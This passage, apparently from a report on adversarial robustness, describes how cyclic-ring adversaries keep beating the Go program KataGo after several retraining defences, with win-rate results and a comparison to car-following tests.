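KataGo's developer began retraining it against that attack in December 2022. At first, 0.08 per cent of its self-play games started from hand-written positions with large rings, and that share later rose to a few tenths of a per cent. The retrained program no longer lost to the original adversary.

Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others. One was nine rounds of retraining, in which the program and the adversary took turns to learn. The other was the vision transformer described earlier. The new adversaries beat all three:

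| Defence | New adversary | Program's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Updated cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Adversary from outside the rounds | 512 | 81% |
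| Nine rounds of retraining | Adversary from outside the rounds | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

These adversaries started from earlier ones and not from random networks, which made their task easier. A real attacker would do the same.

The results support the view that retraining mostly moves the weakness. Over the nine rounds, the program learned to beat each adversary in more than 95 per cent of games, but the next adversary usually learned to win again. All the adversaries used a ring, with small changes to its size, its position or the stones inside it. People find these variations equally easy to defend against, but the program seemed to learn each one separately. Training the adversary from outside the rounds took less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the program.

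The weakness also appears to have shrunk. At 4,096 visits, the original adversary beat the original program in 97 per cent of games, while the adversary from outside the rounds beat the retrained program in only 4 per cent, and further training didn't help that adversary. However, the adversary from the last round won 42 per cent even when the program searched 16 times as much, so a tester who had only the weaker adversary would have thought the defence almost complete.

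The car-following results are more encouraging than the Go results, which may be because car-following has fewer ways to fail. A lead car on a straight road can only speed up or slow down, so 25 adversaries may cover most of what it can do. A Go board allows far more variations than nine rounds can explore. City traffic is probably closer to Go in this respect, although a driving adversary has to obey physics and, in many tests, leave the driver a way to avoid a collision.

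Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one known attack took little computing power, and they think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust. The obstacle is the computing power needed to find those attacks. In their nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as retraining the program.
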